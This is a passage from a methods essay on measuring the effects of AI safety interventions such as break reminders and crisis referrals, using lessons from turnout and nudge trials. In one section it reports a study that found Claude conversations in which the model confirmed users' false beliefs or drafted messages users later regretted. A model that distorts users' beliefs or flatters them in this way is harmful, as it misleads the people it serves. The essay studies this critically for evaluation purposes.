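Among everyone assigned, the rate is 5.82% in the treatment group and 6.00% in the control group, so the ITT is −0.18 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.075. Dividing by the uptake rate of 12% (24,000 out of 200,000) gives a CACE of −1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.62. The company can calculate all of this without shadow triggers.

With shadow triggers, the company can compare the 24,000 users in each group whose sessions passed an hour. Of the reminded users, 48.5% continued past two hours, against 50.0% of the controls. The difference is again −1.5 points, but the standard error is now 0.46, so the 95% interval narrows from about −2.7 to −0.3 points to about −2.4 to −0.6. To predict the effect of a launch, the company multiplies −1.5 by 12% and again gets −0.18 points, with a standard error of 0.055 instead of 0.075.

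The two methods give the same estimate only because exactly 24,000 users in each group passed the hour mark. In a real trial the counts would differ slightly, and so would the estimates.

An analyst who ignored assignment might compare users who saw the reminder with everyone who didn't, which includes the 200,000 controls and the 176,000 treatment users who logged off within the hour. Of these 376,000 people, 12,000 (3.2%) had a session over two hours, compared with 48.5% of the reminded users. The reminder would appear to have increased the share of users with long sessions by 45 percentage points, when it actually prevented about 360 long sessions.

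Triggered analysis improves precision only modestly in this trial, reducing the variance by a factor of less than two. Under Deng and colleagues' rule of thumb, which multiplies the variance by the trigger rate, a 12% rate would reduce it by a factor of about eight. The rule assumes that untriggered users' outcomes vary as much as everyone else's, but here they don't vary at all, because nobody who leaves within an hour can have a two-hour session. Dropping these users removes only the chance variation in how many users stay past an hour.

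The gain would be much larger if the company instead counted who came back the next day, and about half of all users did, whether or not they had a long session. The CACE from the full comparison would then have a standard error of 1.3 points, while the triggered comparison would still have one of 0.46, so its variance would be about eight times smaller.

### When the groups stop being comparable

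Shadow triggers work only if the intervention does not affect who triggers, and this condition often fails. Chen, Liu and Xu (2018) report in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* that about 10% of triggered experiments at LinkedIn used to be biased. Schultzberg and Ankargren write that the most common cause of groups with the wrong relative sizes at Spotify is badly designed filters for who counts as exposed. *Taxonomy Of Causes*, a catalogue of reasons for such mismatches, lists wrong trigger conditions and missing logs for the control group.

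Repeated reminders are the most likely source of trouble for an AI company. On a second day of the invented trial, 12,000 of the triggered controls might have another session of over an hour, compared with only 10,000 of the reminded users, because the others have cut back. Half of the controls' second sessions (6,000) would last more than two hours. The reminded users who came back for another long session would be the most determined, so 54% of their sessions (5,400) would last that long.

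The right method is to include each user from their first trigger onwards and count everything they do afterwards. Counted this way, the reminded group had 17,040 sessions over two hours, or 0.71 per user, and the control group had 18,000, or 0.75 per user. An analyst who instead pools every triggered session from both days will wrongly conclude that the reminder did nothing, because 50.1% of the reminded sessions and 50.0% of the control sessions passed two hours.

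A limit on how often a reminder appears can also remove treated users from the log. LinkedIn tested a promotion at the top of its feed and stopped showing it to members who had clicked on it or seen it more than twice. The code checked this limit before logging. Control members never saw the promotion, so they never reached the limit and the code kept logging them, but it stopped logging treated members who had reached it. Because LinkedIn began counting partway through the rollout, the treatment group's count left out these members, who were the most active. An app has the same bug if it checks whether it has already reminded someone today before it writes the log entry. Logging before applying the limit fixes this.

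In other trials, the treatment changes which users are selected. LinkedIn uses a classifier to sort members into those who are looking for work and those who aren't, and recommends jobs differently to each group. In a trial on members who weren't looking, a better recommendation model led some of them to view more job pages. The classifier then relabelled them as looking for work, which removed them from the trial. The same could happen with a chatbot that estimates a user's age or level of distress from their behaviour. If the estimate depends partly on late-night use, and a reminder for teenagers reduces late-night use, some reminded teenagers will be classified as adults and drop out of the log. The company should use each person's classification from before assignment.

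Bias also arises if the detector differs between the groups, which can easily happen when a company launches a new reminder and a new detector together. Suppose the old detector flags 24,000 control users, half of whom go on past two hours. In the treatment group, the new one flags the same kind of people plus 6,000 milder cases, of whom 20% go on. Even if the reminder does nothing, 44% of the flagged users in the treatment group will pass two hours, against 50% in the control group, so the reminder will appear to have a six-point effect.

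In this example, the unequal counts would reveal the problem. If engineers had tuned the new detector to flag 24,000 people as well, the counts would match, but the two detectors could still pick different people. The company should therefore run the same detector silently in both groups. A trial that lowers the threshold for crisis referrals can do the same by logging, in both groups, when a conversation's risk score first crosses the lower threshold.

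Sometimes the intervention affects people before it appears. Schultzberg and Ankargren give the example of a new feature that makes a page load more slowly, so that impatient users leave before they scroll down to it. Users who have learned to expect a reminder at one hour might stop after 55 minutes. In either case fewer people trigger in the treatment group, and those who do are more persistent than the controls who trigger. Chen and colleagues detect such differences in the counts with the chi-squared test, which adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the two groups. If 24,000 controls and 23,400 reminded users trigger, the expected number is 23,700 in each group and the total is 7.6. A figure that large would arise by chance about once in 170 sound trials.

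If the counts fail the test, the triggered comparison is no longer reliable and the evaluator has to compare everyone assigned. If they fail because users anticipated the reminder, the CACE is unreliable too. People who stopped at 55 minutes reacted to a reminder they never received, which violates the exclusion restriction. The ITT remains valid and includes their reaction.

A more common mistake is to compare treatment users who saw the reminder with all control users who would have been due to see it. Suppose the reminder should appear for 24,000 treatment users but fails to load for 1,000 of them, perhaps because they have a poor connection. The analyst should not compare the remaining 23,000 with all 24,000 controls, since some of those controls have poor connections too. Johnson and his co-authors call the equivalent comparison in advertising a frequent misconception. The correct method,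 which they used for ghost ads, is to compare all 24,000 treatment users with all 24,000 controls, then divide the difference by the share of treatment users for whom the reminder loaded. Here that changes the estimate from −1.5 points to about −1.6.

### Triggers inside a conversation

Guidance inside a model's replies has no simple trigger, unlike a break reminder. If a company is testing a model trained to refer people to helplines more readily, it needs to record the first reply in which the new model would give a referral and the old one wouldn't. To find that reply in both groups, the company has to generate both models' replies to each message, show the user one of them and have a classifier check both for a referral. The classifier will make the same mistakes in each group.

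This method fails if the treatment group talks to the new model from the beginning. By the tenth message the two groups' conversations will have diverged, and a trigger at that point no longer selects comparable users. A cleaner design gives everyone the old model until their first trigger, then switches only the treatment group to the new one. It measures the effect of the referral and what follows it, which is narrower than the effect of replacing the old model entirely.

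Generating every reply twice also takes a lot of computing. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) shows that finding every trigger is resource-intensive in general, and that the bias from checking only a sample shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample's size. A company could reduce the computing further by first using a lightweight filter to pick out messages that mention distress, provided it runs the same filter in both groups.

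### Offers that control users never see

For tools that users choose to turn on, such as Trusted Contact, there may be nothing to log in the control group. A user who never got an invitation can't accept or decline it, so the company can't know what they would have done. Deng and colleagues call this one-sided triggering. A placebo invitation to another feature, such as a new voice, would run into the *Shakespeare in Love* problem, because the people who accept it are unlikely to be the people who would name a friend for emergencies.

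Dividing the ITT by the uptake rate still works here, though its standard error is larger. Deng and colleagues propose a way to recover some of the precision. Users who declined the invitation got nothing, so on average they should behave like the control users who would have declined. The analyst uses the treatment group to estimate how likely each kind of user is to decline, and weights the control users accordingly. Any remaining gap between the decliners and the weighted controls should be due to chance. The same chance variation also affects the ITT, so subtracting a suitable multiple of the gap from the ITT makes the estimate more precise. In one real experiment this cut the variance by a factor of 60, which made the standard error nearly eight times smaller.

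The method depends on the weighted controls resembling the decliners, much as Imai's matching depended on the people who didn't answer the phone resembling those who did. It is more reliable than matching because it starts from the randomised comparison and the analyst can test whether the gap between decliners and weighted controls is larger than chance would produce. But the invitation itself can also cause a gap. Someone who declines to name a trusted contact has perhaps just spent a minute thinking about whom they would name, and may ring that person the same evening. The adjustment would remove part of that phone call from the estimated effect of the invitation, as if it were noise. When an invitation could have this effect, the evaluator should report the unadjusted ITT.

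## Measuring what users do

Shadow triggers show which users to compare. The evaluator also needs a record of what those users did afterwards, and turnout researchers have an unusually good one. Every US state with voter registration keeps a list of its voters and marks who voted. As Pew Research Center explains, these records cover every election. Researchers who draw a trial's sample from the list can look up whether each person they assigned voted, including people who never opened the door and would never answer a survey. Election officials don't know who was in which group, so they have no reason to make more mistakes in one than in the other. Researchers also don't have to ask people whether they voted, which matters because people consistently overreport voting. Ansolabehere and Hersh's *Validation* compares survey answers with voting records in all fifty states to study this problem.

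*Measuring Voter Registration and Turnout in Surveys* reports that several methods of matching survey respondents to government records severely underestimate how many are registered. Trials that draw their participants from the voter file avoid this problem because they don't need to match anyone to it. Errors in the file that are equally common in both groups change the estimated effect only slightly. If officials lost the records of 2% of all votes, a true effect of 2 percentage points would appear as 1.96.

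The file shows whether people voted but not whom they voted for. Researchers who want to know whether a canvass changed anyone's mind therefore have to find another measure, as does anyone studying AI users. The main candidates are:

| Measure | What it covers | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product logs | Everything users do in the app | Other apps and life offline |
| Automated classification | What users and the model write | What users do after the conversation |
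| Surveys | Feelings and behaviour anywhere | People who don't answer |
| Donated chat histories | Conversations that companies don't share | People who won't donate |
| Outside records | Calls, bills, exam marks | Often, which user made the call |

### Product logs

Usage logs come closest to the voter file in coverage. Every assigned user has one, and a user who never returns is recorded as zero minutes, not as missing data. But a log covers only one company's product. If a break reminder cuts use of a chatbot by ten minutes a day and six of those minutes move to a rival's app, the log shows a fall of ten minutes when total use fell by only four. The reminder causes this switching only in the treatment group, so it biases the estimated effect, and a larger trial would not reduce the bias.

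Zhao and colleagues' browser extension limited this problem by blocking rival services too, but a company can't do that to its customers. It could instead ask a few hundred randomly chosen users in each group to share their phone's screen-time report, which counts every app on that phone. This sample would be too small to measure the reminder's effect precisely, but it could show whether a large share of the lost time had moved elsewhere.

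Even a complete log may record the wrong behaviour. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) studied about 20 million searches on a search engine for Tor, a network that hides who its users are. Just over three million of them triggered a warning aimed at people looking for child sexual abuse material. The search engine showed different wordings on randomly chosen days, and all of them drew more clicks on help resources than a neutral message. But the rate of searches that triggered a warning did not detectably change after the new warnings launched.

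The evidence on clicks is stronger than the evidence on searches, because the wording was randomised, while the launch was studied with a before-and-after comparison that could miss a small fall in searches. Still, an evaluator who counted only clicks would have reported a success without learning whether people searched for the material less.

### Classifying conversations

Some outcomes appear in the text of later conversations, such as whether a user talks about self-harm again the following week. Measuring these takes a classifier, probably a language model, as logging referrals does. If the classifier's error rates are the same in both groups, its mistakes shrink the measured effect by the factor s + t − 1, as they do measured uptake. If the error rates differ between the groups, the mistakes can produce an effect where none exists.

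Suppose 2% of conversations in each group involve a real crisis, and the classifier catches 70% of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations in the control group and 1.5% in the treatment group, perhaps because the new model mentions helplines more often and the classifier treats a helpline number as a sign of crisis. The measured rates are then 2.4% and 2.9%, so the new guidance appears to have increased crisis conversations by a fifth, although the true rate is the same in both groups.

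*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works out the size of this error for a comparison of two equal groups. Let Z be 1 in one group and 0 in the other, and let ε be the classifier's error. Suppose ε averages +δ/2 in the first group and −δ/2 in the second, so that the errors cancel out overall. Then:

estimated difference = true difference + Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

The covariance is δ/4 and the variance is 1/4, so the estimate is wrong by δ. The paper's example compares people of different political affiliations, but the algebra is the same for a randomised trial. Random assignment makes the people in the two groups alike, but it doesn't ensure that the classifier is equally accurate on text the intervention has changed.

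The estimate also depends on which classifier the researcher picks. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that even the leading language models disagree with one another, so each has its own pattern of errors. Human reports can cause the same problem. *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (2025) discusses a randomised trial in which errors in clinicians' reports could bias a simple difference between the groups.

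The remedy is to check a random sample by hand in each group. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, start from this estimate for each group:

corrected rate = classifier's rate + average of (human code − classifier's code) in the sample

The correction removes the bias on average, but the sample adds chance error. In the invented example, if people coded 10,000 randomly chosen conversations from each group, the standard error from sampling would be about 0.19 points. Using only the hand-coded conversations would give a standard error of 0.20 points, so for an outcome this rare the classifier adds almost no precision.

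Mozer and colleagues get more precise estimates from the same amount of coding by sampling some kinds of text more heavily, especially those where the classifier's errors vary most, and then weighting the results. Here that would mean sampling more flagged conversations, since about half of the flags are wrong. If 2,000 of the 10,000 in each group came from flagged conversations, the standard error would fall to about 0.13 points. The coders should not know which group a conversation came from. In a trial of new guidance, they may need to see only the user's messages, since the model's replies would reveal the group. Hand coding also requires people to read private conversations, which calls for permission or very careful handling.

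### Potential for harm and harm itself

The largest published attempt to find harm in Claude conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), relied on a classifier to analyse 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The study was led by Anthropic researchers and examined what they call situational disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

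A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded this potential in the rest from none to severe. A conversation in which Claude confirmed a user's belief in a government plot would count as severe potential for distorting reality, whether or not the user acted on it. Distorting reality was the most common category of severe potential, at 0.076% of conversations.

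They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted and the user had sent. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures probable lower bounds because privacy rules limited them to single conversations. The figures also exclude users who regretted sending a message but never told Claude.

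Either measure would be a flawed outcome for a trial. Potential depends partly on what the model writes. If a company trained its model to stop giving verdicts on users' relationships, the measured potential would fall almost by definition, even if users made the same decisions as before. The count of actual harm depends on users coming back to report it, so a reminder that made people chat less would seem to reduce harm by giving them fewer chances to express regret.

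The classifier's accuracy is also less certain than it sounds. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a classifier that graded every severe case as moderate would also meet that standard. The grades are accurate enough to show that severe cases are rare and that they are more common in conversations about relationships than about software. A trial would need more accurate grades to detect a 10% relative change in a rate of 0.076%.

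User ratings would be a worse measure, because conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those where a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. A company that judged safety interventions by user ratings could remove one that worked. Sharma and colleagues recommend randomised trials, user interviews and analysis across several conversations as next steps.

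### Surveys and the people who don't answer

Surveys can measure things that logs and transcripts can't, such as sleep, loneliness and the use of other chatbots. Their main weakness is that people drop out, and the intervention can affect who does. Hopkins, Bailey and Rogers studied an experiment with 56,000 Wisconsin voters during the 2008 presidential campaign. Canvassers' attempts to persuade people who rarely voted made those people less likely to answer a later survey.

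The same could happen with a break reminder. Suppose each group has 300 heavy users, 60% of them lonely, and 700 light users, 30% of them lonely, and the reminder has no effect on loneliness. In the control group, half of the heavy users and half of the light users answer the survey, and 39% of those who answer are lonely. In the reminder group, half of the light users answer but only 30% of the heavy users do, because the reminder annoyed some of them. About 36% of those who answer in this group are lonely, so the reminder seems to have reduced loneliness by three percentage points.

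A method from the economist David Lee puts limits on this kind of error. It assumes that the intervention affects responding in only one direction, here that the reminder puts some people off answering and encourages nobody to answer. In the example, 500 people in the control group answered and 440 in the reminder group, so the control group's answers include 60 from people who would not have answered if they had seen the reminder. Nobody knows which 60, so the analyst tries both extremes. Removing 60 lonely people leaves 31% lonely in the control group, and removing 60 others leaves 44%. The reminder's effect on loneliness among people who would answer either way is therefore between a fall of 8 percentage points and a rise of 5.

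These limits can be wide even when dropout looks modest. In Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment, more of the control group dropped out than of the two-week group. The final estimate was a fall in loneliness of 0.16 standard deviations. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, Lee's method gives a range from a fall of about 0.4 to a rise of about 0.1. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers would narrow the range. The finding may well be right, but its p-value doesn't reflect the uncertainty from unequal dropout.

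### A cheaper survey design

Most people don't open the door and most don't answer surveys, so a persuasion experiment can need a huge sample. Typically, researchers assign people at random, canvass half of them, and then phone everyone to ask one question. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, propose a different order:

1. Write to people on the voter list and invite them to an online survey that asks several questions about the attitude in question, among many unrelated ones.
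2. Randomly assign only the people who answer it.
3. Send canvassers to both groups, with the real message for one and an unrelated placebo message for the other.
4. E-mail follow-up surveys only to people whom the canvassers reached, in both groups.

The baseline survey finds people who are willing to answer, so canvassers don't visit people whose opinions the researchers will never learn. It also measures each person's attitude before the visit, which lets researchers remove much of the chance variation from their results. A single question measures attitudes poorly, because people answer the same question a little differently each time. In Broockman and colleagues' own trial, the correlation between earlier and later answers was about 0.5 for a single question and 0.9 for an index that combined several.

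The savings follow from two cost formulas. Let V be the variance the researchers will accept, with outcomes in standard deviations. A is the contact rate, T the cost of one attempted visit, S the cost of one completed survey and F the number of follow-up surveys. R₁ is the response rate to a first survey, R₂ the response rate among people who have already answered one, and ρ the correlation between earlier and later answers. Then:

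usual design: cost = (4/V) × (1/A²) × (F × S + T/(2R₁))

new design: cost = (4/V) × (1 − ρ²) × (F × S + (T + S)/(A × R₂))

In their main example, canvassers reach a quarter of people at $3 a visit, each survey costs $5, and there are two follow-ups. Only 7% of people answer a first survey, but 75% of those answer another. For a standard error of about 0.045 standard deviations, the formulas give:

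| Design | Variable cost |
| --- | --- |
| Usual design | $1,006,000 |
| Placebo only | $363,000 |
| Online baseline with an index, no placebo | $113,000 |
| Placebo and online baseline, one question | $79,000 |
| All four practices | $20,000 |

The usual design has to assign about 457,000 people, and the new one about 2,000. These figures exclude fixed costs such as training canvassers, and they depend heavily on the response rates. Broockman and colleagues also work through the example of a health visit in Liberia, where nearly everyone is at home and online surveys are expensive. In that setting, the cheapest design is a phone survey with a baseline and a placebo but no index.

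Broockman and colleagues tried the full design in Los Angeles in 2015, when volunteers went door to door to increase support for legal abortion. Of the 1,982 people who answered the baseline survey, the volunteers reached about 450, and around 80% of those answered each follow-up. The canvass had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. They estimate that the usual design would have needed conversations with about 46,000 voters, which would have taken the volunteers over a decade.

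People who take several surveys about a subject might guess the purpose of the trial and give the answers they think the researchers want. The surveys came from a university and the canvassers from a separate organisation, to make the link between them harder to spot. The trial found no effect, which is mildly reassuring, because answers meant to please the researchers would have produced an apparent effect unless they cancelled out a real one in the opposite direction.

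An AI company could use nearly the same design. It would survey users before assigning them to groups, show the reminder to one group, and send follow-up surveys only to people who had a reminder or a shadow trigger, which replaces the placebo. It wouldn't need a baseline survey to measure time spent chatting, because it could use last month's log. A survey about loneliness or sleep should come from an outside university and ask about other things too. The questions could still make people in both groups chat less, as a consent form might.

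The baseline also helps with dropout. If the people who stop answering in the reminder group were lonelier at the start than those who stop answering in the control group, the researchers can see this and adjust for it.

### Donated chat histories

Researchers outside a company can ask users to share their conversations. For *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, a study of the companion app Character.AI, researchers built a browser extension that let participants export their chats and delete anything sensitive before sending them. The researchers received chat histories from 237 people.

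Donors were not typical of the survey's respondents. Single people had about 50% higher odds of donating, and people with higher well-being were less likely to donate. The supplementary material describes donors as more intense users, but its regression shows the opposite after controlling for their other characteristics. The researchers corrected for selection with a Heckman model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and uses it to adjust the results. In a version with few variables, the correction works only if the model describes donation well, and the researchers can't check people who donated nothing.

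A trial would also have a problem if the intervention changed who donates. People who had just seen a warning about sharing private information with a chatbot would probably be less willing to donate their chats. The evaluator can limit this by getting consent and setting up the export before assigning participants to groups, so that they don't have to decide again whether to share later conversations. Participants can still delete messages or withdraw, and Lee's method applies to those cases too.

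### Records outside the app

The closest counterpart to the voter file would be a record that someone else keeps for another purpose, such as exam marks for a homework prompt or helpline calls for a crisis referral. Helpline callers are often anonymous, but a company could still compare two referrals by showing each group a different phone number and asking the helpline how many calls each number received.

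This doesn't work if the control group gets no referral, because people in it who find the helpline on their own will call the same ordinary number as everyone else. The company could instead randomise by region and compare total calls, but it would have few regions, and its users might make only a small share of the calls. Calls also don't show whether the caller was safer afterwards.

Outside records can be useful for measuring behaviour, as in the dormitory trial in Beijing, which used room meters and shower bills to measure electricity and hot water use. The trial's paper, *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, notes that most research on persuasion by language models measures attitudes and intentions instead. It cites a trial of chatbot conversations about HPV vaccination in which the increase in parents' intentions had disappeared by 45 days.

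A trial randomly assigned 233 students to one of three kinds of weekly message from a chatbot on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. One group got a text report of their usage, the second got the same report as an image, and the third got the image plus advice that a language model had written for them. The trial had a four-week baseline and ran for five weeks over the winter of 2024–25. It enrolled at most one student per room, so no two participants shared a meter.

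| Group | Fall in electricity use | Fall in hot water use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text report | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Image report | 16.0% | 11.5% |
| Image report and personalised advice | 32.4% | 14.1% |

Rooms in the personalised group used 0.56 kilowatt-hours a day less than rooms in the text group (p = 0.014). The difference in hot water, 3.6 litres a day, was less certain (p = 0.087). All three groups got a usage report, so the trial shows only what personalised advice adds to a report. The 14.1% fall in the text group could have come from the reports, the weather or the students' knowledge that they were in a study.

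This data collection was also weaker than using a voter file, because students looked up their own figures each day and sent them to the chatbot. The figures seem accurate, since checks flagged fewer than 1% of comparable electricity entries. But the researchers excluded anyone with more than 40% of their daily entries missing or invalid, which left 169 students in the electricity analysis and 166 in the hot water analysis, less than three-quarters of those assigned.

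Exclusion rates were similar across the groups, and the electricity result held up under Lee's method, so dropout probably doesn't explain that result. Even so, students who got tired of the chatbot and stopped replying could be missing from the results. The trial could have kept them if the university had sent their readings directly to the researchers, with the students' consent.

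## How large an effect to expect

After choosing a measure, an evaluator needs a rough estimate of the effect to decide how large a trial to run. Someone who expects a break reminder to change the behaviour of one user in ten will run a trial too small to detect a change in one in a hundred. They may then dismiss the reminder, even though that smaller effect could be a good result for a message that costs almost nothing. Voter turnout experiments are the best source of realistic figures because researchers have run hundreds of them using the same outcome.

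### Turnout by method

Mann and Haenschen, in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, reanalysed 240 American field experiments that Green and Gerber had gathered for a 2019 book. They separated major elections, meaning the even-year general elections in which voters choose the House of Representatives, from minor ones such as primaries and mayoral elections. The table shows the average rise in turnout, in percentage points:

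| Method | Per person reached, major | Per person reached, minor | Per person assigned, major | Per person assigned, minor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canvassing | 3.05 | 4.58 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Calls by volunteers | 2.28 | 3.62 | 0.2 to 0.3 | about 0.4 |
| Calls by paid callers | 0.74 | 1.66 | about 0.04 | about 0.1 |
| Social-pressure mail | | | 1.38 | 2.45 |
| Other mail | | | 0.28 | 0.46 |
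| Texts from unfamiliar senders | | | 0.22 | 0.58 |

Mann and Haenschen report a CACE for visits and calls and an ITT for letters and texts, since a campaign can't see who read a letter or text. To make these estimates comparable, the last two columns show the effects of visits and calls multiplied by a plausible contact rate: 25–30% for canvassers, 10–12% for volunteer callers and 6% for paid callers.

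Per person reached, canvassing is about twice as effective as a letter that applies social pressure, for example by telling people that others can see whether they vote. Per person assigned, the letter does better in both kinds of election, because most people are out when canvassers visit. To match the letter, canvassers would have to talk to about 45% of their list in a major election and 53% in a minor one. These thresholds are the letter's ITT divided by canvassing's CACE (1.38 / 3.05 and 2.45 / 4.58). Canvassers reached 28% in New Haven and 17% in the part of Denver they got to. Volunteer callers would need to reach about 60% and 67%, and paid callers couldn't match the letter even if everyone answered.

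Reaching people has also become harder. Mann and Haenschen write that professional callers reached 36% of people in 1997 and only 6% in 2018, but their source is a Pew Research Center report on response rates to telephone surveys. Someone who refuses a long survey may still listen to a half-minute reminder to vote, so the contact rate for campaign calls could be higher. Even if paid callers reached 20% of people, they would raise turnout in a major election by only 0.15 percentage points. Many of the canvassing and phone trials are old, so the effect of each conversation may also have changed.

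Low uptake can also reverse the ranking of two AI safety interventions. A banner that every user sees may change more people's behaviour than an invitation to name a trusted contact, even if the invitation has a far larger effect on the few who accept it.

Depending on the method, effects are 33% to 76% smaller in major elections than in minor ones. Mann and Haenschen offer two reasons. First, people who stay at home in a presidential election are less interested in politics and harder to persuade. Second, people in the control group also hear from many other campaigns, so the experiment measures the effect of one more message. In a minor local election, the canvasser may be the only person who mentions the vote. Similarly, a warning probably adds less in a chatbot that already shows several than in one that shows none.

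Expected effects on turnout have fallen considerably. Gerber and Green note that the few experiments before 1998 found that short phone calls, visits and even single letters raised turnout by 10 or 20 points. The New Haven experiment, run in a midterm, found a smaller effect of 8.7 points per conversation, but that is still nearly three times the average for major elections. The current averages may be too high for the biggest elections. Only 40 of the 240 experiments took place in presidential years, and the average effect of mail in those years was 0.05 points, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.33.

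### Social pressure, text reminders and Facebook

Individual messages can have effects far from the average. In the Michigan experiment that supplied Coppock and Green's data, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008) tested two letters besides the civic duty letter and the neighbours letter. One that told people researchers were studying whether they voted raised turnout by 2.5 points, and one that listed only the household's own voting record raised it by 4.9. The neighbours letter raised turnout by 8.3 points, more than three times the average for social-pressure mail in minor elections, so its effect would be a poor guess for the next letter of this kind.

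An AI company shouldn't show a user's chat hours to the neighbours, so the nearest acceptable counterpart is a dashboard like Claude's Reflect, which shows people their own record. The Michigan letter that showed people their own voting record also put pressure on them, because it came from a stranger who had looked up the record and promised to write again after the election. A dashboard that only the user sees lacks that pressure, so the letter's effect of 4.9 points probably overstates what a dashboard could do.

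Text reminders to vote are closer to a break reminder, because they are short, impersonal and easy to ignore. Before the 2006 election, Allison Dale and Aaron Strauss ran an experiment with about 8,000 newly registered voters and found that a text raised turnout by 3.0 points. Many turnout researchers thought only personal contact could mobilise people. Dale and Strauss argued that people who have just registered already want to vote, and that a noticeable reminder is enough for some of them. By the same reasoning, a break reminder should work best on users who already want to stop, and a company could check this by asking users about their goals before the trial.

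Later trials found smaller effects. Mann and Haenschen found an average effect of 0.68 points in major elections for texts from organisations that people had agreed to hear from. If Dale and Strauss texted about half of their sample, their estimate of 3.0 points had a standard error of about 1.1 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 5.2. The true effect in their trial may therefore have been much smaller than 3.0 points, and close to the later average.

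*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond et al., 2012) describes the largest trial of an on-screen message, which ran on Facebook on the day of the 2010 midterm elections. About 60 million American adults saw a message at the top of their feed with a link to find their polling place, a button marked "I Voted" and pictures of friends who had clicked it. About 600,000 others saw the same message without the pictures, and a similar number saw no message.

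The researchers matched about six million of these users to public voting records. People who saw the message with their friends' pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw nothing. The message without pictures had no effect on turnout. Adding the pictures raised the share who pressed "I Voted" by about 2.1 points, so a company that measured only clicks would have overestimated the pictures' effect on voting about fivefold.

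Bond and colleagues also estimated that each close friend who saw the message raised a user's chance of voting by about 0.22 percentage points. They estimated that the message produced about 60,000 extra votes from people who saw it and 280,000 from their friends. Comparing the groups misses nearly all of the friends' votes, because Facebook showed the message to 98% of users, so the control group's friends had seen it too. Chatbot messages are mostly private, and a break reminder doesn't show the user's friends, so an evaluator should not expect its effect to spread between users to anything like this extent.

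### Trials that nobody publishes

Published averages can greatly overstate an effect if researchers write up only the trials that worked. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) measured this problem for nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. It compared 26 trials from academic journals with all 126 eligible trials by two American "nudge units", teams that use behavioural science to improve public services. Typical nudge-unit trials tested a letter encouraging members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan, or a postcard from a city asking people to repair their homes.

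| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 243 |
| People | 505,337 | over 23 million |
| Typical size of a treatment group | 484 | 10,006 |
| Share of the control group who did the desired thing | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average effect | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

Small trials that find a statistically significant effect often overestimate it. Suppose a nudge raises take-up from 26% by 1.4 points. With 484 people in each group, the standard error is 2.8 points, so an estimate has to be at least 5.5 points to be significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published trial of that size will overstate the nudge's effect by a factor of about four or more. With 10,000 people in each group and take-up of 17%, the standard error is about 0.5 points, so an accurate estimate of 1.4 points would be significant.

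DellaVigna and Linos found signs that journals favour significant results. Papers whose strongest result narrowly reached the usual threshold for significance outnumbered those that narrowly missed it by more than four to one. They estimated that a trial with no significant result had only about a one in ten chance of being published. Correcting for this lowered the average effect in the journals from 8.7 percentage points to 3.2, with a standard error of 1.9. The nudge units kept a record of every trial, but academics had written up only 16 of the 126, and significant results were over-represented among those.

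DellaVigna and Linos's working paper concluded that selective publication and small samples could explain the whole gap between 8.7 and 1.4. The final version, *RCTs to scale* (2022), attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves. For instance, the academic trials used more face-to-face contact, while the government trials relied on letters and e-mails. An AI company's messages are more like those letters and e-mails.

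The 1.4-point average also excludes changes to defaults, which tend to have larger effects. It applies to an app that suggests a break, but not to one that turns on quiet hours by default.

DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the results of the nudge units' trials. The median forecast was 4 percentage points, nearly three times the actual effect. Among people who ran nudges professionally, the median was 1.95 points, presumably because they had seen their own failures as well as the successes published in journals.

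Turnout research has the same problem, but the direction of the bias is less clear. Mann and Haenschen point out that campaigns keep quiet about tactics that fail, and also about tactics that work, because rivals could copy them. Technology companies have reasons to keep quiet about both too. TikTok's finding that its 60-minute prompt barely reduced teenagers' use became public through a state's lawsuit.

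### Warnings and prompts in everyday use

Some of the best evidence on warnings that people see while working comes from a hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Their employer sent them fake phishing e-mails over eight months in 2023. In four randomly chosen groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a page explaining how to spot such e-mails, while those in the control group saw an ordinary error page.

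On average, the trained groups fell for the test e-mails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of e-mail mattered far more. In the control group, 1.6% of people fell for a message about resetting an Outlook password, compared with 31% for one about a change to the holiday policy. An employer that tested its staff before and after training could easily have credited the training with a drop that came from using a less tempting e-mail in the second test.

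The 1.7-point effect is an intention-to-treat (ITT) estimate, because it includes people who never clicked and so saw no training. A little over 56% of employees had clicked at least once by the end, and fewer had in the earlier months. If the error page taught the control group nothing, the effect per person trained was at least about three points.

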